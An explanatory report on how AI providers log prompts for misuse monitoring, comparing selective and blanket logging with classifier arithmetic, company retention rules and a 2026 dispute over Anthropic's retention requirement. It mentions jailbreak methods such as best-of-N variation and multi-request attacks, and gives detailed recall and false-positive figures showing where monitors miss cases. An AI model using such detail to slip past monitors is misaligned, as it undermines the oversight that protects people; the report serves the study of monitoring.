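# Selective and blanket logging in AI misuse monitoring

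## What is being chosen when a provider decides what to log?

A small share of the prompts sent to AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comes from people seeking help with breaking into computer systems, fraud, weapons or the sexual exploitation of children. Misuse monitoring means finding and stopping these attempts and blocking whoever is behind them. It depends heavily on records, because investigators can examine only what the company has kept. Logging here means keeping the text of the prompt and the answer after the model has replied.

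Under selective logging, a provider keeps the content of only the requests that an automatic classifier has flagged as suspicious. Under blanket logging, it keeps the content of all requests for a set period. Industry terms tend to obscure this difference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that apply while a model is in use, has entries named "abuse monitoring" for both Google's cloud service, whose standard tier logs prompts when a classifier flags suspicious activity, and OpenAI's API, which logs all use by default.

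### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a model for a script that checks a company's network for a particular unpatched flaw. The company's administrator and an intruder would word this request in much the same way.

Every request first passes through the first-stage classifier, an automatic check that uses little compute. The classifier scores the request and flags it if the score is above some threshold. Microsoft's classifiers check both prompts and answers for defined categories of harm and assign each a severity level. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

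The system then answers, refuses, or does something in between. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to get malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's replies. Anthropic goes further for biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, themselves language models, that check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. The system would probably answer the request for the network script, since defenders need such scripts too.

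Next, the provider either logs the content by storing it or discards it. According to Microsoft Tech Community, when storage for abuse monitoring is turned off for a Microsoft customer, any check happens in memory during the request and the text is then discarded.

Stored content can go through a second, slower analysis. A first-stage classifier has to finish while the user waits. Anthropic's offline monitors run later, without the same limits on time and computing power, so they perform better but cannot stop the answer. The company uses them to estimate how often misuse gets past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers raise false alarms. Microsoft also has language models re-examine flagged material to confirm the first result. Human review comes last, if it happens at all. Authorised Microsoft employees can retrieve individual requests by ID number, with a team manager's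 approval each time. Depending on what they find, Microsoft may ask the customer about it or suspend the account.

### Scanning, storing, keeping and reading

Providers make four separate decisions about the requests they receive: which ones a machine scans, which ones to store, how long to store them, and who may read them. People often confuse these decisions when they argue about monitoring, so "we monitor all traffic" sounds like "our staff read all traffic".

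A provider can scan every interaction without storing it. OpenAI offers some business customers zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement not to store their prompts and answers after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that automated systems still evaluate each of those customers' interactions individually. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets the rules for the company's most capable models, likewise states that real-time classifiers are applied to all traffic, including that of customers with ZDR. Without stored records, however, a provider cannot go back and re-examine an interaction. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier marks as potential child sexual abuse material, because the law requires the company to report such material.

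A provider that stores conversations must also decide who can read them. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days for the models it designates "Google Frontier Models". Its employees may review flagged prompts from customers on the standard online terms. The logs also exist for customers with a negotiated master agreement, but Google has no right to have people review them. Anthropic also limits human access, though in a different way. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can open retained conversations by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

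The retention window, the time before deletion, also varies independently of how much a provider stores. Google keeps flagged prompts from its ordinary cloud models for up to 90 days, but keeps all traffic from certain outside companies' models for only 30. A blanket log can also become something close to a selective one when its window closes. Anthropic automatically deletes its record after 30 days, except for what its systems have flagged or the law requires it to keep.

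### Measuring the first-stage classifier

How much the choice matters depends on how well the classifier performs. Four measures describe its performance. The table shows a hypothetical day of 1,000 requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all requests that are misuse, is 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall, the share of misuse that the classifier flags, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are misuse, is 16 of 65, or about 25%.

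The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that are flagged, differs from the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the classifier flags one harmless request in twenty, yet three flags in four are false alarms because harmless requests far outnumber misuse. A provider cannot solve this by moving the threshold, since a lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests.

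The same quantities fix the size of a selective log. Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. The share of traffic that the classifier flags is then

p = πR + (1 − π)F

which for the table gives 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065, or 65 requests in 1,000. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) uses this formula for cameras that inspect cloth, where a cheap first check decides which images go to a more expensive one. That first check caught all 20 defective images in a set of 249, but it also passed on 113 of the 229 sound ones, so 85% of what it forwarded was false alarms. The application is remote but the arithmetic carries over: when the thing sought is rare, the false-positive rate largely determines how much the log holds. For the gravest kinds of misuse the base rate is presumably far below 2%, and precision falls with it.

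A second check on the flagged requests improves precision but can lower recall. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for testing computer defences, analyses the case in which a second stage receives only what the first has flagged. If the two stages make their errors independently, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. With a second-stage recall of 75% and false-positive rate of 10%, the 65 flagged requests in the table shrink to about 17, of which 12 are misuse. Precision rises from 25% to about 71%, while overall recall drops from 80% to 60%. Even a perfect second stage would leave recall at 80%, because the four misuse requests that the first stage missed never reach it. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because two checks that use the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs, and then the second adds little.

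### The range of storage rules

At one extreme, the provider keeps none of the 1,000 requests after the model has answered them, so the classifier can act on each request only as it comes through.

A provider can also keep metadata or classifier scores without content. OpenAI is introducing a version of this for ZDR customers, in which it receives the category and severity of an alert and the customer keeps the text. With scores alone, a provider can notice that one account has drawn forty flags in a day, but it can't check whether those flags were false alarms. Scores also don't help much in finding the four missed requests, because their low scores look like those of the 931 harmless ones alongside them.

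Keeping flagged content only, the rule of selective logging, preserves 65 requests from the table, among them 16 of the 20 cases of misuse.

A provider can partly fill the gap by also storing a random sample of the unflagged requests. A 10% sample of the 935 unflagged requests would add about 94 to the log, with roughly a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the four missed cases. That is poor detection, but over enough traffic the sample lets the provider estimate how much the classifier misses. OpenAI has a similar rule for its Decisions API, a service for developers, but only under Private Retention, an arrangement it can impose on customers otherwise approved for ZDR or a similar exemption. Under that arrangement, it may retain "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated review. Its default for the same service is ordinary abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps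 for up to 30 days. Microsoft, by contrast, samples a customer's prompts and answers after it has detected signs of abuse, which reduces the reviewers' workload but tells them little about misuse that showed no such signs.

Under blanket logging, the provider keeps all 1,000 requests, both the 20 cases of misuse and the 980 harmless ones, until the retention window ends. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets such a rule for the Gemini API, the company's interface for developers, with a 55-day window.

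### The case for each

Selective logging exposes fewer people's content. In the table, it stores 49 harmless requests, while blanket logging stores 980, and nobody can steal, subpoena or misread a prompt that the provider has discarded. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the enterprises Anthropic consulted generally saw the safety value of retention, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with it. OpenAI reports the same complaint. Both companies are promoting products that address this complaint, which is some reason to treat their accounts with caution, though Anthropic was describing resistance to its own policy.

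The case for blanket logging is that it keeps evidence the classifier did not recognise. Some of that evidence is single requests that the classifier should have flagged. Other requests could not fairly be flagged alone by any classifier, because they belong to a campaign, one misuse effort spread over many requests, sessions or accounts. If the person who wanted the network script returns a week later for help with wording a ransom demand, the new request changes how the script should be interpreted, but selective logging may not have kept the script. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. It also cites espionage and data extortion, which its classifiers can detect only across many requests.

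Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasted the two companies' positions on this question. They disagreed less than the headline suggests, since both held that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. They differed over who should hold the content while a machine looks for the pattern, and whether the provider's staff should ever be able to read it.

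Storing all traffic allows a kind of re-checking that a selective log does not. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use a second classifier. In confirmation, it re-examines what the first flagged, and a request counts as harmful only if both flag it. In screening, it re-examines what the first let through, and a flag from either is enough. In one test of screening, recall rose from 88% to 92% and the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 4.3%, and the second classifier had to examine 58% of all requests. A log of flagged requests supports only confirmation. A provider could screen without storing anything by running both classifiers as traffic passes, but it would have to run the stronger check in real time and could not re-examine past traffic with a classifier developed later.

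From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the company's own risk report. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. A log of flagged requests would have been empty, but Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could re-scan them. It used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to test the safeguards). Staff read the 62, along with 30 of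 the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic caught nobody by re-scanning the full record, but the results gave it grounds to think there had been little to catch, and people had to read only 92 transcripts. This was possible because the transcripts went back eleven months. With a 30-day window, Anthropic could have re-scanned only about the last month of the gap.

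## What do AI companies keep today?

In late 2026, the most common retention period is 30 days, but companies apply it very differently. Anthropic treats 30 days as a maximum for some models and a minimum for others. Most providers have one rule for ordinary use and others for approved business customers or their most capable models.

### Anthropic

Anthropic keeps most conversations on personal plans for Claude, its assistant, until the user deletes them, which for monitoring purposes is blanket logging with no fixed end. Users can delete a chat at any time, and the company then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026. If a user lets Anthropic train models on their chats, the company may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

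Anthropic keeps chats longer if its automated systems flag them as violating its usage policy. It keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. No person has to confirm the flag first, so the company can keep false alarms just as long. At the 25% precision in the earlier hypothetical table, three quarters of the flagged chats would be harmless.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same two periods for business customers. The company deletes prompts and answers from unflagged API traffic within 30 days, unless the law or the enforcement of its policies requires longer, the customer uses a service with longer storage, or the two sides have agreed otherwise. Under one such agreement, ZDR, Anthropic stores prompts and answers only where it must to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it still keeps the classifier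 results.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has applied a stricter rule to its Covered Models, the ones it considers a substantial step up in capability and in risk if misused. It lists six: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designated the day the rule took effect; their 5.1 versions, added on 31 August; and their 5.2 versions, added on 9 November. Each Fable model is the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart, with additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but only approved partners can use Mythos.

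Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, on every platform that offers the models. This makes little difference to businesses that had already accepted the ordinary API terms, and none to consumers, whose chats Anthropic was already storing. The rule was aimed at organisations with ZDR, which had to turn on retention to use the new models. They could do so for a single workspace, a separately configured area of their account, and keep ZDR in the others.

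Anthropic has loosened the wording of its rules on reviewing and deleting conversations since June. The original version of *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* let employees open a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing, and they had to use tools that prevented copying and export. Anthropic now gives a flag for potential harm as just one example of when review can happen, and it no longer mentions the block on copying. The exception to the 30-day deletion has also widened. In June it covered content that was part of a safety investigation, which a person presumably had to open, but now a flag from the automated systems is enough. This may only be an edit to match the two-year rule for flagged content, and the list of Covered Models still refers to an investigation.

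### OpenAI

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps no such logs for audio transcription, audio translation or its moderation tool.

OpenAI's customers can apply for either of two exemptions, and those that get one are responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. The first, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, except for images and files in rare cases. OpenAI may still store the text outside those logs to make a product work. For example, its Responses API stores response data for at least 30 days by default. The second exemption, Zero Data Retention (ZDR), excludes content from the abuse logs in the same way and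 also overrides any request to store responses. Even then, OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts.

OpenAI can withdraw both exemptions. It reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for them for a specific customer, after telling the customer in writing, and it then applies one of two substitutes:

- **Private Retention.** OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, but nobody reads it unless the law requires human review.
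- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can impose this where it is reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep, and have its staff read, whatever its classifiers detect as a potential violation. The rest of the customer's traffic stays exempt.

Safety Retention is selective logging in the strict sense, applied only to one customer's use of certain models. It is an odd fit for its purpose, because OpenAI uses it when there is a specific reason to worry about severe misuse but still discards everything the classifier misses. It does let a person check the flags, which Private Retention ordinarily does not allow.

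Some customers' traffic is also left out of the default blanket log because of where they want their data stored, regardless of how risky their use is. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan, India or any other region outside the United States must first get approval for one of these special arrangements.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Many businesses use these models through a cloud company, which runs them on its own machines and may keep the records itself. Microsoft, for example, samples only after signs of abuse, which is a form of selective logging.

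Google's logging rules depend on the model. On its cloud service, it keeps either all traffic for 30 days or only flagged prompts for 90 days. Keeping the larger log for less time limits how much data it holds at any time. The Gemini API does not fit this pattern, as it keeps all traffic for 55 days.

Anthropic's rule for Covered Models applies on all three clouds. On Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, customers must enable retention to use a Covered Model but can keep ZDR for other Claude models. On Microsoft Foundry, the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a ZDR customer has to open a separate one for Covered Models. In June, Anthropic wrote that data retained through Bedrock would stay in "your AWS environment". It now writes that the data "stays in AWS", which places the log with Amazon but no longer suggests the customer controls it.

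### The rules side by side

The table lists the rules by how much companies keep under them, from least to most. A dash means that the rule has no fixed retention period or that the company's general description of it doesn't give one.

| Rule | Content kept for monitoring | Period | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, storage turned off | None | – | Nothing |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None, except images flagged as potential child sexual abuse material | – | Nothing, with one exception |
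| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, except images and files in rare cases | – | Nothing in the abuse logs |
| Anthropic, ZDR | None as a rule, but classifier results remain | – | Scores only |
| Microsoft, general rule | A sample, taken after signs of abuse | – | Part of the suspicious traffic |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content | – | Flagged only |
| Google, ordinary cloud models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Flagged only |
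| OpenAI, Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests | – | Flagged plus a sample |
| OpenAI, API default | Nearly all | Up to 30 days | Everything |
| Google, frontier and certain outside models | All | Up to 30 days | Everything |
| Google, Gemini API | All | 55 days | Everything |
| Anthropic, API default | All | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Everything |
| Anthropic, Covered Models, including on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry | All | At least 30 days | Everything |
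| Anthropic, personal plans | All | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Everything |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, only approved business customers get the rules near the top of the table. Axios noted that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover its free or paid consumer plans. A company's position in the table depends partly on what it can negotiate. The safety argument for this is that an AI provider knows more about a vetted company with its own security team than about an anonymous subscriber. This argument fails when somebody steals the company's credentials, and Anthropic made credential theft one of its main arguments in the dispute that followed its June rule.

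### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic announced the 30-day requirement on 9 June, together with Fable 5. In the announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, the company said the data would help defend against "complex and novel attacks", including new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and help it identify and reduce false positives.

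A blanket log could plausibly serve the second purpose, since it lets a provider test a revised classifier on a month of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before. It attributed part of that drop to letting the new model look for software vulnerabilities and did not credit the retained data, so the figure is weak evidence for the log's value.

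Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described the rule to corporate buyers as mandatory for all traffic, overriding any zero-retention terms they had already signed. It also cited Anthropic's figure that safeguards diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. Anthropic was therefore asking its zero-retention customers to hand over more than twenty times as many sessions as a selective log based on those safeguards would have held.

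GitHub (2026) offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant from launch and told customers that the model required data retention "to operate Anthropic's safety classifiers". This was imprecise, because only the later analysis across requests needs a log.

Within a day, The Verge reported that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was restricting its own employees' use of the model. Reuters relayed the report on 10 June in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026). According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's lawyers were still evaluating the new terms.

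Over the summer Anthropic discussed the problem with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The objections Anthropic later published are mostly practical. A company that adds another "trusted data vendor" has to notify all its own customers and update contracts. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports, so customers wanted their own cleared staff to examine any flag. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, made the stronger claim that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and European data protection law. Anthropic wrote only that many had found it "difficult". The published objections fit a dispute about contracts and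 clearance better than a general legal ban, though Anthropic had an interest in the milder reading.

Anthropic had foreseen at least some of this. It published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In a passage quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the requirement would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called the measure essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. Expecting to lose business over a safeguard is better evidence than the usual assurances that a company probably believes in it, but does not show that the safeguard works.

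The risk report also argued that retention helps protect customers, which might have appealed to them more. Attackers sometimes take over a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer's own systems, data or employees. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that covered the report from a cybersecurity angle, described this as the more grounded case for retention. It noted that Anthropic had seen such attacks in production and had caught several of them only by looking across requests.

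On 19 August, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that automatically analyses text across requests without showing it to OpenAI's staff. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content, and that many organisations could not do this and meet their obligations. It called ZDR a "clear promise", but its terms let it withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for a specific model.

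Anthropic's change of course became public the next day. *Response to customer criticism*, a trade-press article, reports that Bloomberg broke the story and that Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Anthropic's coding product, confirmed it. A source told Reuters that business customers would still have to retain their data for 30 days but could keep it on their own cloud infrastructure. The source also said the plan had been in development for months. This is credible even from someone close to the company, because Anthropic could hardly have consulted 100 customers overnight. OpenAI's announcement may still have affected when the news came out.

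On 1 September, Anthropic formally announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer stores the log and automated systems analyse it there. Because the system was not ready, Anthropic also gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The 30-day retention rule remained the default for every customer without an exemption, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement overstates the change. Anthropic limits the temporary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement to customers' own internal business applications, although certain products built on Claude may extend it to their eligible business customers. The arrangement covers only the Fable models, not Mythos, which has lighter safeguards, and Anthropic can modify or withdraw it.

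Even so, the temporary ZDR was the larger concession. With customer-held storage, the customer keeps a 30-day record, whereas ZDR leaves Anthropic no record to search. Less than three weeks after calling retention essential, Anthropic agreed to waive it for some users of its most capable generally available model. Limiting ZDR to internal applications reduces the risk, since the people sending requests are mostly employees of a known company. It protects much less against a stolen key, because an intruder using it looks like part of the company.

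Both companies have since begun to deliver their new systems. OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the product as a public beta, available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry support still to come. Customers pay for the storage.

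Going into December, a business could therefore use Fable 5.2 under any of three rules. By default, Anthropic or the cloud company hosting the model keeps everything for at least 30 days. Eligible customers can instead hold the log themselves or, for now, have no monitoring log at all. Anthropic calls both of these options "zero data retention", so a customer can't tell from the term alone whether the customer stores the prompts or nobody does.

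## How do rare misuse and costly misses affect the choice?

How much safety a provider gives up by keeping less depends mostly on how rare the misuse is and how much damage an unnoticed case does. When misuse is rare, a full log looks wasteful because nearly everything in it is harmless. But if a single missed case could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even a small chance of catching it might justify a great deal of storage.

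### Precision when misuse is very rare

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a classifier's precision from the other three measures. With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The denominator is p from the earlier formula, the share of traffic that is flagged. When misuse is very rare, almost all flagged traffic is harmless, so precision is roughly πR/F.

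Consider a provider that receives 100 million requests a day, of which 10 are catastrophic misuse, such as real help with a biological weapon. Its first-stage classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are purely illustrative. On an average day they give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

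About one flag in 11,000 identifies actual misuse. The classifier in the earlier table of 1,000 requests had higher miss and false-alarm rates, yet one in four of its flags was correct because the base rate of misuse was 2%, compared with one in 10 million here.

Under selective logging, this provider discards one harmful request a day along with 99.9 million harmless ones. Halving the false-positive rate would halve the log, but the provider would still discard that harmful request. Raising recall to 99% would reduce the loss to one harmful request every ten days and barely change the size of the log.

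### The argument from intrusion detection

Researchers in network security met this problem a generation earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, that share rises to 42%. If the detector catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson wrote that no one would then care when the alarm went off.

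Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. He compared his requirement with the test results available at the time. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and a few came close to meeting the requirement. He also noted that detection rates fell sharply when testers tried attacks that were new to the detectors.

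An AI provider faces a harsher version of this problem. For half the flags in the running example to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag at most nine requests in 100 million, and its actual rate is about 11,000 times that. Growth can make the problem worse, because precision halves if harmless traffic doubles while misuse stays constant. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, and AI traffic will presumably also grow faster than misuse.

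The base-rate argument is about human attention, though, and storing logs takes little of it. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties. He drew on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false, but he admitted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Storing 100,000 harmless requests a day is easy, but reading them at a minute each would take about 1,700 hours, a full working day for more than 200 people. The argument is therefore a weak objection to storing flagged content, but a strong one to having staff read it all or punishing users because of one flag.

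*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) explains that acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Keeping a flagged request also lets a provider wait, putting off judgement until a slower check has run or the same account has drawn another flag.

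Counting flags by account does not reliably identify misuse, because false alarms cluster in certain accounts. If they fell at random, fewer than one in a billion harmless accounts that sent 20 requests would draw five or more, so five flags would be close to proof. But much of what a virologist types looks suspicious to a biology classifier. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that a set of safeguards against helping rivals build frontier models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Flags that cluster like this point to a user's profession at least as readily as to misuse.

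### What this implies for each storage rule

The table applies the running example to the main storage rules.

| Rule | Requests kept per day | Misuse among them | Misuse per million kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or scores only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Flagged only | about 100,000 | 9 | 90 |
| Flagged plus a 1% sample | about 1.1 million | 9.01 on average | 8 |
| Everything | 100 million | 10 | 0.1 |

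A provider that keeps no content and blocks every flagged request turns away about 11,000 harmless ones for each harmful one.

Keeping only flagged content preserves nine of the ten harmful requests in one thousandth of the space that blanket logging needs. Adding a 1% random sample makes the log eleven times as large but captures the missing request only about once in 100 days. With misuse this rare, a provider might need years of sampling to get a usable estimate of what the classifier misses.

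Under blanket logging, the missing request is in the log, but someone still has to find it among mostly harmless requests. If the provider re-scans the unflagged traffic with a second classifier that catches half of what the first one missed, again with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will get about 99,900 false alarms a day and find one harmful request every two days. A full log is therefore far more useful to investigators who already know where to look. If the victim of an attack comes forward and investigators trace it to one account with 500 requests, a person can read all 500, of which perhaps a tenth are relevant.

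Axelsson also examined the opposite error, in which a detector raises no alarm during an intrusion. He found "no cause for concern", because intrusions are so rare that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct. In the running example, when the classifier raises no alarm, it is correct about 99.9 million times for each time it is wrong. But his model counts errors without weighing their consequences, and for a provider worried about catastrophe, that one miss may matter more than all the false alarms together.

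### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Based on the published figures, 90% seems a fair guess for recall. The false-positive rate is much harder to estimate from them, because the companies mostly report recall or the change in false positives since an earlier version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes a monitor with two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns a risky subject, and if it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. The card also reports an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra thus refused more of the harmful requests, but it also wrongly refused benign ones nearly five times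 as often, at 4.7% against 1%. These rates combine the model's own refusals with the monitor's blocks, and they come from a biosecurity test, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. At a rate of 4.7%, the provider in the running example would wrongly refuse 4.7 million requests a day.

The same card shows how much a false-positive rate depends on what a company chooses to prohibit. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks in which a defender builds a trial exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. The model completed 2.4% of them under ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. Most of that gap is deliberate, since OpenAI reserves such work for people it has verified. An unverified defender who asks for this help is harmless but still outside the policy, and a log of flagged requests would contain many like theirs.

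Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a similar trade-off. Because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for its cyber classifiers and accepts that they will block some benign work. The classifiers still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut fallbacks, in which the system hands a query to a weaker model, by about 85% in the company's tests. If all the eliminated fallbacks were false alarms, at most about 15% of the original ones were justified.

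OpenAI published the most detailed recall figures in July 2026, for GPT-5.6. They remain relevant because OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

| Recall of the two-stage monitor | On prompts | On answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

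Overall recall for cyber cases, shown in the last column, is 80.6%, barely better than checking the answers alone. If the checks on prompts and answers failed independently, and the monitor missed a case only when both failed, recall would be about 95%. Assuming that the three figures cover the same conversations, the two checks mostly fail on the same cases. Their failures overlap less in biology, but recall is still below the almost 99% that independent failures would give.

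OpenAI built the test set from borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real use, cases its own investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in practice. The borderline cases are harder than typical misuse, which should push measured recall down. The investigators' cases push it up, because somebody had already found them and misuse that nobody has noticed cannot be in the set. It's unclear which effect is larger. OpenAI also reported 93.5% recall on "key prompts" from red-teamers who attempted six new tasks modelled on novel biological threats, but called that result early. None of these results measure recall against people who adapt their wording to get past the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute, given unusual access, kept finding ways through the cyber safeguards, often within hours.

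In 2025, OpenAI reported 84% for ChatGPT Agent's misuse monitor, according to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*. That figure came from a different test set, so the rise to 94.8% in biology is not a reliable measure of progress.

The best public evidence of an everyday flag rate is Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, which Forrester passed on to corporate buyers and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also quotes. A session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and only one request triggered the fallback in each affected session, 5% of sessions would come to 0.25% of requests, not far from the 0.1% in the running example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the new classifiers trigger on topics related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so a fallback is not a finding of misuse. The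 rate can also change quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of how many harmless exam questions the classifier blocked, cautions that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. The August update to the biology safeguards did cut fallbacks sharply.

At 90% recall, the provider in the running example misses 365 harmful requests a year. At OpenAI's recall figure for biology it would miss about 190, and at the figure for cyber about 710.

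### A break-even rule

Suppose a provider already keeps its flagged traffic and is deciding whether to keep the rest for 30 days as well. Five quantities matter over that period:

- **m** is the number of harmful operations that the classifier misses.
- **q** is the chance that the extra log leads someone to avert the harm from one of them.
- **L** is the loss averted when that happens.
- **N** is the number of unflagged requests.
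- **c** is the full cost of keeping one of them, including security, legal work, lost customers and the risk to people's privacy.

The expected benefit of keeping everything is m·q·L, and the cost is N·c. The provider should keep everything when

m·q·L > N·c

Dividing both sides by N gives the break-even cost, the most that keeping one request may cost before the log stops being worthwhile.

In the running example, 100 million requests a day makes N about 3 billion over 30 days, and 300 of those requests are harmful. If each operation consists of ten harmful requests, there are 30 operations, and if the classifier misses a tenth of them completely, m is 3. If q is 5% and L is $100 million, both of which are guesses, the expected benefit is 3 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $15 million. That is half a cent per request.

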